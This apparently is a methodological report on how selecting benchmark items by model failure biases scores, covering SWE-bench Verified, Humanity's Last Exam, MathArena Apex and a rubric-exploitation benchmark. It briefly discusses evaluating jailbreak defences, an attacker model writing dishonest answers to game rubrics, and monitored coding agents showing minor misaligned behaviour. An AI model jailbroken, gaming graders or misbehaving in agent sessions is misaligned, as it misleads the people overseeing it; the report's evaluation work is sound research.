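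The filter did find real flaws. Eleven of the 12 other models answered between 52% and 79% of the rejected items blind, so the items Haiku could guess were mostly guessable for other models too. But stronger models could also guess many items that Haiku couldn't. Ovcharov conjectures that filters built with today's models will fail against later ones in the same way.

### Keeping every item that any model failed

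Phang and colleagues suggested combining several different reference models, so that the penalty doesn't fall on just one. The simplest way is to keep every item that at least one of them failed. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark that tests LLM judges, which are models that compare two answers and choose the better one. Each of the 2,092 items has a question, a correct answer and a similar answer with a planted error. Seven judges compared each pair of answers, and the 245 pairs that at least one judge got wrong form a hard subset.

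This rule selects every item that any of the seven judges got wrong. If an evaluator scores the same runs that selected the items, each judge therefore has exactly as many errors on the 245-item subset as on the full set of 2,092. Dividing by the smaller number multiplies every error rate by about 8.5. The judges stay in the same order, and the gaps between their error rates grow by the same factor.

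A new judge is scored differently from the original seven, because its errors on the other 1,847 items aren't counted. In a hypothetical example, one of the seven judges makes 50 errors, for an error rate of 2.4% on the full set and 20.4% on the subset. A new judge makes 60 errors, 20 of them on items that all seven got right. Its error rate is 2.9% on the full set but 16.3% on the subset, so it ranks higher on the subset despite making more errors overall.

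The scores that Li and colleagues publish don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because they include runs with the two answers swapped. Only mistakes in the original order add items to the subset, and the correct answer always came first in that order. A judge that tends to choose the first answer would make most of its mistakes in the swapped order, and those mistakes wouldn't add any items to the subset.

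Another problem with this rule is that most of the items can come from the weakest reference model's failures. The full set has equal numbers of four types of planted error, but 62% of the items in the subset involve a made-up fact. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer on only 12.5% of those, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge, chose it on 92.4%. A large share of the "hard" items therefore seem to be there because weak judges failed them.

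Li and colleagues recognised that their selection was circular and built another hard set without using the judges' errors. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro make the choice less obvious in about 288 items by adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one, leaving the planted error in place. This worked for 139 items.

The gap between the judges Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini shrank from over 60 points on the failure-selected subset to 25 on the constructed set. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 89.7% to 76.3%, while GPT-4o-mini rose from about 27% (a figure implied by other results in the paper) to 51.1%, roughly chance. Some of the change must come from differences between the items, but we'd expect a smaller gap once the set no longer consists of the judges' own errors.

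On the failure-selected subset, Sonnet 4.5 was 11.3 points behind Claude Haiku 4.5 at noticing that an answer had left out an essential condition. On the constructed set, it was 3.4 points ahead, but only 30 items tested this and the difference is well within the margin of error. On both sets, judges with high overall accuracy weren't necessarily good at noticing omissions.

The constructed set isn't fully independent of the judges either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the answers and is also one of the seven judges. It ranked third on the set, just behind the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewriting the answers may not have affected its rank, since GPT-4o wrote all the original flawed answers and ranked only sixth as a judge. Still, using a rewriting model from outside the group would have removed the doubt.

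### Keeping only what every model failed

Evaluators can also require every reference model to fail. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, used this rule to build a problem set called Apex. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's researchers searched 2025 competitions for problems that looked too hard for current models. They tested Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 four times each on every candidate problem. The 12 problems that no model solved in any of its four attempts became Apex. Another 48 problems, with at least one failed attempt and at least one successful one, went into the Apex Shortlist.

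Requiring sixteen failures protects well against luck if the four models have similar abilities. A problem that each model would solve one time in five has only a 3% chance of getting into the test. If only one model can solve the problem, and it succeeds one time in five, that chance rises to 41%.

The four reference models score exactly zero on Apex in the attempts used to select its problems. A fifth model of the same age and ability could easily score higher, because nobody removed the problems that only it could solve. Evaluators can compare the four with each other on fresh attempts, with some caution, but comparing one of them with a model that wasn't used for selection is unfair to the reference model.

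*Beyond Benchmarks* names the four models used to select Apex's problems and gives the selection rule, but doesn't discuss how the rule affects their scores. It argues elsewhere that a metric should above all be unbiased, because one that systematically favours some models can rank them wrongly. Apex doesn't meet that standard when a comparison includes any of the four. Apex is also very small, with each problem worth 8.3 points. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that MathArena's proof-writing competitions, with 6 to 12 problems each, are too small to compare models reliably.

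Apex can still be used to track progress. By May 2026 the best model scored 80% on it and 94% on the Shortlist, so it could solve most of the problems that four leading models had failed to solve in August 2025.

### When filtering leaves the ranking alone

The strongest evidence that filtering can be harmless comes from SMART, a method Gupta and colleagues used to shrink three question sets. Its test for easy items is a cautious version of the rule in the judge benchmark, because it keeps an item if even one of the seven reference models answers with low confidence.

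Gupta and colleagues ranked 29 models on the original and filtered sets and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when the order is identical. The values were between 0.95 and 0.98, so only about 4 to 10 of the 406 possible pairs of models changed order on each dataset.

They also compared accuracy on each set with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. To check whether the choice of items mattered, they repeated the comparison with random subsets of the same size:

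| Correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings | Original set | After SMART filtering | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

Only the ARC result clearly improved after filtering. The MMLU result barely changed, and the CommonsenseQA result was slightly worse. SMART also removes near-duplicates, which made up over 12% of ARC, so the improvement there may not have come from removing easy items. Overall, filtering cut the amount of testing by a third to two-thirds with little or no loss of agreement with human preferences.

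Even so, the published data show an advantage for models outside the reference set. Multiplying error rates by the number of questions gives each model's total errors on ARC before and after filtering. For the six reference models in the published accuracy table, between 85% and 88% of errors remained. The share was only 74% for Llama-3-8B, 63% for Qwen-7B-Chat and 56% for Gemma-7B, none of which were reference models. Presumably, many of these three models' errors were on questions that were easy for all seven reference models, which the filtering removed.

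The filter narrowed some gaps. Yi-34B, a reference model, led Llama-3-8B by 1.9 points on the full ARC set but by only 0.3 points after filtering, although removing easy items normally widens a gap. Gemma-7B went from 2.6 points behind Qwen-7B-Chat to 1.3 points ahead. Most of the other models stayed in order because the models outside the reference set that stood to gain the most were too far behind the reference models to catch up.

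SMART probably changed the rankings much less than AFLite because it used seven models from different organisations instead of one, and removed only questions on which all seven agreed. Another likely reason is that the best model still scored 83% on the filtered ARC, whereas near-guessing scores made the filtered MNLI rankings very unstable. Removing a question that every tested model would pass can't change their order, and SMART's unanimous rule comes close to removing only such questions as long as the tested models resemble the reference models or are better.

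The number of reference models matters too. Gupta and colleagues removed 49.6% of MMLU on average with random groups of four models, and 43.0% with all seven, so adding three models restored over 900 questions. An eighth model would presumably restore more. Until someone adds it to the filter, the filtered benchmark counts its failures on the easy questions only if they fall in the 10% that Gupta and colleagues kept at random.

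## Are the selected items hard, or are they faulty?

A model can fail an item because the answer key is wrong, the question has two reasonable readings, or the tests for a coding problem reject correct code. A perfect system would fail these items too, but this report has so far counted such failures as the model's own. Selecting on failure keeps nearly all the faulty items and discards most of the sound ones, so a stress set contains a larger share of faulty items than the full set does.

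Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty and every model fails them. A model that fails 10% of the 950 sound items has 95 genuine failures and 145 in total, so faulty items make up 34% of its failures. A better model that fails only 2% of the sound items has 19 genuine failures and the same 50 faulty ones, which are now 72% of the total. If $f$ is the share of faulty items and $q$ is the model's failure rate on sound items, then

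$$\text{faulty share of failures} = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,q}.$$

| Failure rate on sound items | Sound items failed | Faulty items failed | Faulty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |

Stress sets therefore become less trustworthy as reference models improve. Even a perfect system would fail 72% of the set built from the better model's failures. The faults also hide progress on the full set. The better model fails a fifth as many sound items as the weaker one, but its overall failure rate is about half as high (6.9% against 14.5%).

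Requiring repeated failures keeps out items that failed by chance, but it makes this problem worse. If we add 50 faulty items to the earlier population of 100 weak spots and 900 ordinary items, selecting on one failed run gives a stress set that is 29% faulty. Requiring eight failures in eight runs gives one that is 75% faulty, because all 50 faulty items but only 17 sound ones fail every run.

Later successes can limit how many of the selected items could be impossible to pass. MathArena chose the 12 Apex problems by requiring sixteen failures, which would let through almost any problem with a wrong answer key. But a later model scored 80% on Apex, so at most two of the problems can be impossible to pass.

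### Items on which people disagree

Phang and colleagues could look for signs of faulty items in MNLI and SNLI because both datasets include the individual labels that five crowdworkers gave each evaluation item. The datasets' creators accepted an item only if at least three of the five chose the same label, and they used that label as the correct answer.

Average agreement on the items the AFLite filter kept was lower when it used a stronger model. Agreement on the items it removed in the first round was high whichever model it used. The number of items kept did not fall steadily as the models got stronger, so the trend isn't simply a result of keeping fewer items.

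A bare majority of five votes is weak evidence for a label. Suppose 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another. Five random annotators will give the less popular label a majority about 32% of the time, so a system that always chose the more popular label would fail about a third of such items. If people split 95 to 5, it would fail only about one in 1,000.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, though. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were hard enough for careful people to make mistakes, ambiguous, or mislabelled. They cite earlier work showing that people can genuinely disagree about how to label such sentences. They suggest collecting more votes on these items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. That makes sense for questions about how people read a sentence, but less sense for a mathematics problem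 or a bug fix, where a vote doesn't settle which answer is right.

Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with several models at once to spread the penalty on the selecting model. That would not help here, because they found that filtering favored low-agreement items whichever model they used.

### Broken tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected from 1,699 candidates in 2024 to remove faulty items from an older benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate. Each task gives a model a reported issue from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the fix. The model's code must then pass tests that the model can't see.

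By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

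- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description doesn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.
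- The other 7 tasks had various other problems.

The 59.4% comes from a set selected for failures, since OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks in that set, so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (about 16%) are flawed. The true figure depends on the 362 unaudited tasks. If 5% of those are flawed, the benchmark has about 100 flawed tasks (20%), and if 20% are flawed, it has about 154 (31%).

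Any flaws in the unaudited tasks are probably different. Since o3 solved those tasks consistently, their tests can't reject every reasonable solution, unless o3 had memorised what the tests required. But some tests may be too loose and accept code that doesn't work. An audit of failures is unlikely to find these tests, because they record faulty solutions as passes.

The audit also lacks a comparison group. All 138 tasks had already passed OpenAI's review in 2024, so the number of flaws found depends on how closely people look. The second team presumably caught many false alarms. To learn how many remained, OpenAI would have needed to run the same audit on some tasks that o3 solved.

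Models sometimes pass faulty items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, based on the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the parameter was added around Django 4.1, so it had probably seen the release notes in training. On tasks like this, a higher score may reflect memory of the published fix more than programming ability, so a stress set full of them could rank models by what they had memorised.

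OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to a summary on the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found that about 30% of the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

### Wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*

The admission rule for *Humanity's Last Exam* was especially likely to let in questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly counted as failing, and the question was admitted.

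Even a low error rate among the submissions could have made a large share of the selected questions faulty. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts came with a wrong answer and the models failed all of those, about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to expert review, or 16%, would have been faulty. Reviewers could remove some of these questions, but Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify a solution that would take more than five minutes to check.

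FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the company used one of its own agents together with outside experts. They found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

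Phan and colleagues ran their own checks on samples of 300 questions and got lower figures. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the whole exam and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if a single expert's disagreement counts against a question. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how much disagreement each one required.

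A team at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, but others changed the answer. For example, one original answer gave the wrong part of the brain as the site of the damage that caused complete paralysis of one of the eye's nerves.

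The team then tested models on the text-only questions, before and after the repairs:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
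| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Repaired questions, meaning those with a changed question or answer, seem to make up about 26% of the text-only exam. This estimate comes from comparing the gains on them with the gains on all questions. Before the repairs, they would have accounted for about 30% of Grok 4.1's failures and 35% of Gemini 3 Pro's, with the other models in between. This fits the formula, in which better models have a larger share of faulty items among their failures.

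The repairs left these five models in the same order on the full exam, so the faults mostly distorted the level of the scores. The faults also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because a confident correct answer counts as a confident error when the answer key is wrong. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%.

These gains may be too large, because the audit was not blind to model results. The team ran several models eight times on each question, and consistent failure could trigger another expert review. During the repairs, a model also received earlier models' answers before proposing a correction. Human experts made the final decisions, but these steps could have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also makes two of the tested models, though one of them, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained about as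 much as its competitors.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

Auditing only failures biases the corrected score upward, because removing failures from a test can only raise the score. Suppose a test has 500 sound items, a model passes 400 of them (80%), and auditors wrongly flag one in ten of the items they read. If they read only the 100 failures, they remove 10 of them and the score rises to 81.6%. If they read all 500 items, they remove 10 failures and 40 passes, and the score stays at 80%.

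Faults among the passes add to the bias. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 items, but the tests wrongly rejected 20 of its answers and wrongly accepted another 20. An evaluator who corrects only the wrong rejections will raise the score to 84%, while correcting both kinds of error leaves it at 80%.

An audit of one model's failures also favours that model over others. If auditors read only the tasks that o3 failed, they can discount o3's failures on faulty tasks, but not another model's failures on faulty tasks that o3 passed. A stress set built from a model's failures has the opposite bias, making that model look worse relative to others.

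The remedy is to audit a random sample of passed items along with the failed ones. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI could have also audited 60 of the 362 tasks that o3 solved. If reviewers found 3 flawed tasks among the 60, that would suggest about 18 among the 362 and 100 in the whole benchmark. Because the sample is small, up to about 5% of the 362 could still be flawed even if reviewers found none.

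Reviewers should not know which items the models passed. A reviewer who knows that every leading model failed a question has more reason to keep looking for a mistake than one who knows they all passed. An evaluator can prevent this by mixing the passed and failed items together, hiding the models' answers, and using the same rule to decide whether each item is faulty. The evaluator can still use model results to find more faults afterwards, as long as the estimated fault rate doesn't include them.

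An evaluator who has a list of faulty items should remove them from every model's score, including the scores of models that passed them. A model that passes 400 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks scores 80%. If it failed all 82 flawed tasks, removing them raises its score to 96%. If it passed 31 of them, the score rises only to 88%. Keeping those 31 passes would reward the model for satisfying tests that a correct solution could fail.

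Evaluators should publish the failure rate before and after removing faulty items, and list the removed items so that others can challenge the removals. They should also separately count items that experts can't settle, such as the 689 uncertain questions in *HLE-Verified*. Removing them all could discard some of the hardest valid items, while keeping them all could leave in faulty items that no model can pass.

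## When is a gain on a predecessor's failures a real gain?

Developers sometimes test a new model on the cases its predecessor got wrong. If they compare the new results with the predecessor's original failures, the new model will usually look better, even if it is no more reliable.

In the earlier population of 1,000 items with a 12.5% failure rate, the old model fails 125 items in one run. An identical successor fails about 66 of those, so it seems to have cut failures by 47%. This apparent gain arises because the test includes every item the old model failed in that run, even those it failed by chance, while the successor gets a fresh run. The successor would also fail about 59 of the 875 items that the old model passed, but the test excludes them.

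The next table compares four possible successors with the old model, which fails 80% of the time on its 100 weak spots and 5% of the time on the other 900 items.

| Successor | Change in failures, against the old model's original failures | Against a fresh run of the old model on the same 125 items | On all 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | −47% | 0% | 0% |
| Same number of weak spots, but 40 of the 100 are on different items | −65% | −34% | 0% |
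| Fails ordinary items twice as often | −45% | +3% | +36% |
| Fails weak spots half as often | −73% | −48% | −32% |

Running the old model again corrects for failures that happened by chance, but the items are still ones that were hard for that model in particular. The second successor has only replaced some weaknesses with others, but it still appears to fail 34% less often. The third is clearly worse than the old model, but the re-run hardly shows it because most of its new failures are on items outside the test. The fourth is a real improvement, but both comparisons exaggerate its size.

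### A gain that vanished on a fresh exam

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a training experiment in which this happened. Schröder trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict what short Lua programs print. The model wrote programs and predicted the output of each one four times. Programs it got wrong at least once went into a pool, with the correct output from the Lua interpreter. In each round, he trained a fresh copy of the original model, the *base*, on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. He ran all three rounds four times with different random seeds.

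His exam had 889 programs that the base model had failed to answer correctly in four attempts. When he ran the base model again under the final test settings, it answered 12 of them correctly. After one round of training, the four new models answered 92, 131, 118 and 121 correctly. None of them lost more than 3 of the base model's correct answers, but the exam could hardly show any losses because there were only 12 to lose.

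Schröder therefore tested the same models on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the base's answers. These are the average scores over the four runs:

| Model | Original exam (base failures) | Fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 24.6% | 16.7% |

On the original exam, half of the total gain came in the first round. On the fresh exam, that round added 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 2.3. The next two rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 points, and both intervals were above zero. So the training worked, but Schröder concludes that selection had inflated the first round's gain on the original exam.

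The fresh exam also revealed losses that the original one had not. After the first round, the models failed 37% of the items the base model had answered correctly and correctly answered 3.8% of those it had failed. The base model had failed about eleven times as many items as it had answered correctly, so this came to roughly 72 losses and 82 gains per model.

Re-running the base model did not reveal the problem. The test always took the model's most likely output, so every run gave identical results and scored 1.3% on the original exam. Training changed which items the model could answer, and the losses could show up only on items the base model had answered correctly.

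Selection may not explain all of the first round's apparent gain, though. The new models got right about 12% of the items the base had missed on the original exam, three times the share on the fresh one. If anything, the original items should have been harder, since the base had also failed them in four earlier attempts. The fresh exam used 78 program templates, including all 25 from the original. Perhaps the first round helped with some kinds of program and hurt with others.

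For each run, Schröder also had a development set of 400 programs that he had not selected by failure. Average accuracy on these sets rose from 45% to 67% over the three rounds, a much larger gain than the 8 points on the fresh exam. The base model had written 300 of the 400 programs, so they resembled the training material. A test set may therefore not represent the wider task even if it wasn't selected by failure.

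### Errors that users flagged

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it compared the model with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. OpenAI does not say in the announcement which model gave the flagged answers or whether it reran GPT-5.2 on those prompts.

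OpenAI probably did run GPT-5.2 again. It notes in the GPT-5.4 system card that its comparison values for earlier models come from their latest versions, although the note is general and doesn't mention the flagged prompts. But if the flagged answers came from GPT-5.2, running it again wouldn't remove the problem shown by the second successor in the table, which appeared to fail 34% less often without being any better overall. GPT-5.4 may well be more accurate than GPT-5.2, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

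OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the set as conversations flagged by users of "our prior models", without naming the models, and warns that it does not represent ordinary traffic. A commentary on the card, *GPT-5.5*, notes that testing on existing failures should in theory give any new model a small advantage.

The size of the gain also depends on what OpenAI counts. It reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contain an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. The 23% probably refers to a drop in the share of claims that are false, which would be compatible with the 3% figure. For example, if GPT-5.4 makes 20 claims per response and 5% are false, while GPT-5.5 makes 25 and 3.85% are false, both models make about one false claim per response.

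Results on other prompts help show how much of a gain might come from selection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets: the user-flagged failures, conversations typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT use, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A grading model with web access checks the answers to all three for errors. According to the release post, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on the flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on the medical, legal and financial prompts.

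The August 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares two newer models with GPT-5.5 Instant on the same three kinds of prompt:

| Approximate cut in factual error rates | Fact-heavy conversations | User-flagged failures | Medical, legal and financial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 30% | over 60% |

Both models improved about as much on the fact-heavy conversations as on the flagged failures. If selection had produced much of the gain, we would expect the largest improvement on the flagged failures, so this is fairly good evidence that most of the gain there was real. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI says all three sets cover scenarios where models are most likely to hallucinate, and doesn't explain in detail how it chose the fact-heavy conversations. The flagged answers may also have come from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant,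 which would have reduced any disadvantage to that model.

### Defences tested on attacks that worked

Researchers who test defences against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model break its safety rules, can make the same mistake. If they choose prompts that beat an undefended model and then add a defence, some of the attacks will fail the second time even if the defence does nothing. The researchers should therefore run the undefended model again alongside the defended one.

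Researchers usually have to select prompts because the collections are so large. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts. Their own experiments used 100 harmful requests and covered 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences.

Researchers can choose prompts by their average success against many models. Suppose they try every prompt once on each of 29 models, then keep the 50 prompts with the highest average success and the 50 with the lowest. A single run either succeeds or fails, so its result can have a standard deviation of up to 50 percentage points. Averaging over 29 models reduces that to at most about 9 points, so far fewer prompts end up in either group by chance.

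But the average still depends on which 29 models the researchers used. Running every prompt a thousand times on each model would remove nearly all the luck, but the ranking would still reflect those models' weaknesses. If most of the 29 are vulnerable to role-play, for example, role-play prompts will fill the top 50. A defence that blocks role-play will then look very effective, even if the model it protects is mainly vulnerable to something else. Each model contributes only 1/29 of the average, so a weakness has little effect on the selection unless many of the models share it.

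Keeping the 50 least successful prompts also helps show whether a defence makes the model respond harmfully to prompts it already handled safely. A test made up only of successful attacks can't show this. Hong and colleagues compared the outputs for each request without an attack, with an attack, and with both an attack and a defence, and found that a defence can turn a previously safe output into a harmful one. They also found that defences could reduce the models' performance on harmless tasks.

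Even a set with both ends doesn't give the success rate over the whole collection, since it leaves out every prompt in the middle.

### Making the comparison fair

An evaluator should start by rerunning the old system under the same conditions as the new one. Recorded answers from the old system are a poor substitute, even for conversations that nobody selected for failure. OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 Thinking on a broadly representative set of conversations and found that its rates of bad behaviour differed from those in the original production data. If OpenAI had compared a new model's fresh answers with the old model's production data, it could have mistaken that difference for a change between models.

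The new model and its predecessor also have to be graded the same way. Hong and colleagues found that one automated judge could change its verdict on the same output when they gave it a different description of the harmful behaviour.

The next step is to add items that the old system passed. Running all of them is often too expensive, but a random sample is enough if the evaluator knows each item's chance of being selected and weights the results accordingly. For a set of user-flagged errors, this means adding conversations that nobody flagged. The evaluator still has to grade the old model's answers in those conversations, because users don't notice every error.

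OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind on its own staff's use of coding agents. It took partly completed sessions from both GPT-5.4 Thinking and an unfinished version of GPT-5.5, without limiting them to sessions in which the old model had misbehaved. It then had both models continue each session from the same point and used the same monitor to look for misaligned behaviour. In this test, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, although nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor.

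With both kinds of item in the test, the evaluator can count losses as well as gains. The identical successor at the start of this section has about 59 gains (items that only the old model failed) and 59 losses (items that only the new model failed), so the net change is zero. Publishing both counts is useful because a net change of zero can also mean that a new model has fixed 59 serious faults and introduced 59 others.

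The last step is a paired comparison of the two models' results, item by item. Items that both models pass or both fail don't affect the net change, so a paired test uses only the gains and losses. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if gains and losses were equally likely. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. In the example, an evaluator who gave each model a different random set of items would need nearly twice as many items per model to measure the change as precisely.

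OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult prompts built around the failures of existing models. The share of safe responses fell from 86.7% for the older model to 70.3% for the newer one on gore, and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content. Both falls were statistically significant on McNemar's paired test. OpenAI doesn't name the models whose failures it used. If GPT-5.3 Instant was one of them, the selection would have favoured the newer model, so the falls would be more convincing than gains of the same size.

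A paired test cannot correct for a biased choice of items. In the first round of Schröder's experiment, all four gains on the original exam had p-values of about 2 × 10⁻²² or smaller, yet the average gain on the fresh exam was indistinguishable from zero.

A significant difference between two models may come from the random seed rather than a better training method. Schröder retrained his final models on the same data with new seeds. Average accuracy barely changed, at 16.9% against 16.7%, but one retrained model gained 87 items and lost 57 compared with its original, enough to pass his test for an improvement. To show that a method is better, and not just one model trained with it, a developer has to repeat the training several times.

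The items may not be independent either. Programs built from the same template tend to be right or wrong together, so 889 programs from 25 templates provide less evidence than 889 unrelated ones. On the original exam, the third round passed the item-level test in all four of Schröder's runs, but when he accounted for the templates, the 95% interval excluded zero in only one run.

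## How far apart are the two rates in a benchmark that reports both?

*ImpossibleRubrics*, the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, gives a full-set rate and a stress rate for each of eleven models. The stress rates are roughly 3 to 5.5 times the full-set rates. The paper also has enough detail to work out how much of that gap comes from luck, the choice of items, and the model that decides what counts as a failure.

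### How a rubric fails

The benchmark has 169 items, each with a question, a small packet of documents and a *certificate*. The certificate explains why the packet can't support the conclusion needed to answer the question, and lists what an honest answer must include and what it must not claim. The items fall into six types, including ones where the evidence is too thin, the question has a false premise, or credible sources contradict each other.

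The model under test, the *generator*, writes its rubric using only the question and the packet, without the certificate. Its instructions don't mention that the question may have no answer. Claude Opus 5 is the attacker, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge. The judge scores the attacker's answer and a prewritten honest one from 0 to 100 without being told which is which. Claude Opus 5 is also the *verifier*, which Qin and colleagues call the Oracle. The verifier checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

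A rubric counts as "exploited", the paper's term for failure, only if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. A tie is therefore a failure, but a rubric that gives a dishonest answer 90 points has not failed if it gives the honest answer 95.

Sonnet's rubric for the ivermectin question, described earlier, failed in this way. It gives 15 points for stating a single percentage, 15 for expressing no uncertainty, and 20 for putting the chance of preventing infection at 0.0%. Under a note to graders, any answer that refuses to give a number loses the first 30 points, which helps explain why the honest answer scored 36 and the attacker's scored 100.

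In practice, the verifier decides nearly every case. Across 2,100 recorded tests, it found 522 violations, and 514 of those answers scored at least as high as the honest one, so rubrics rarely gave a dishonest answer a lower score. The better rubrics seem to work by giving the attacker less reason to write a dishonest answer.

### Eleven models on both sets

The next table gives each generator's failure rate on the main set of 150 items and on the stress set of 45. Rank 1 is the most robust generator, and an equals sign marks a tie.

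| Generator | Full-set rate | Stress rate | Ratio | Full-set rank | Stress rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 4.4 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% | 4.2 | 2= | 2= |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 51% | 5.1 | 2= | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 42% | 4.0 | 4 | 2= |
| Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 5.1 | 5= | 5= |
| Opus 4.8 (reference) | 13% | 71% | 5.3 | 5= | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% | 4.4 | 7 | 5= |
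| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% | 4.1 | 8 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (reference) | 18% | 96% | 5.3 | 9= | 10 |
| Haiku 4.5 (reference) | 18% | 98% | 5.4 | 9= | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% | 3.2 | 11 | 9 |

The three reference generators are almost certainly Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Qin and colleagues don't name them outright, but they resample these three models on the stress set and compare them type by type on the main set.

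All three references rank lower on the stress set than on the full set. Of the other eight generators, only GPT-5.6 Luna does. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst full-set rate by a wide margin, yet it ranks above two of the references on the stress set.

The references also have the three largest ratios, as we would expect if selection penalises the systems used to select the cases. If a generator's role were unrelated to its ratio, the references would have a 1 in 165 chance of taking the top three places. But all three come from Anthropic and predate its Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so some other shared trait could be responsible. Their lead is also narrow, since Luna and Sonnet 5 both have ratios of 5.1.

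The ratio between the two rates is limited because a stress rate can't exceed 100%. GPT-5.4-mini fails 26% of the full set, so its ratio can be at most 3.8, which is part of the reason it has the lowest ratio. The limit for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 is about 5.6, and both are close to it.

Many of the small differences in rank mean little. Sol failed 15 of the 150 items and DeepSeek failed 25, but even that difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gap between GPT-5.4-mini's 39 failures and Haiku 4.5's 27 is similarly uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time if the two had faced separate random samples.

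### How 44 failures fit with 27

Haiku 4.5 failed 44 of the 45 stress items but only 27 of the 150 items in the main set, or 18%. These rates look incompatible if the main set includes all 44 of those stress items, because Haiku 4.5 would then have failed at least 44 of the 150, or 29%.

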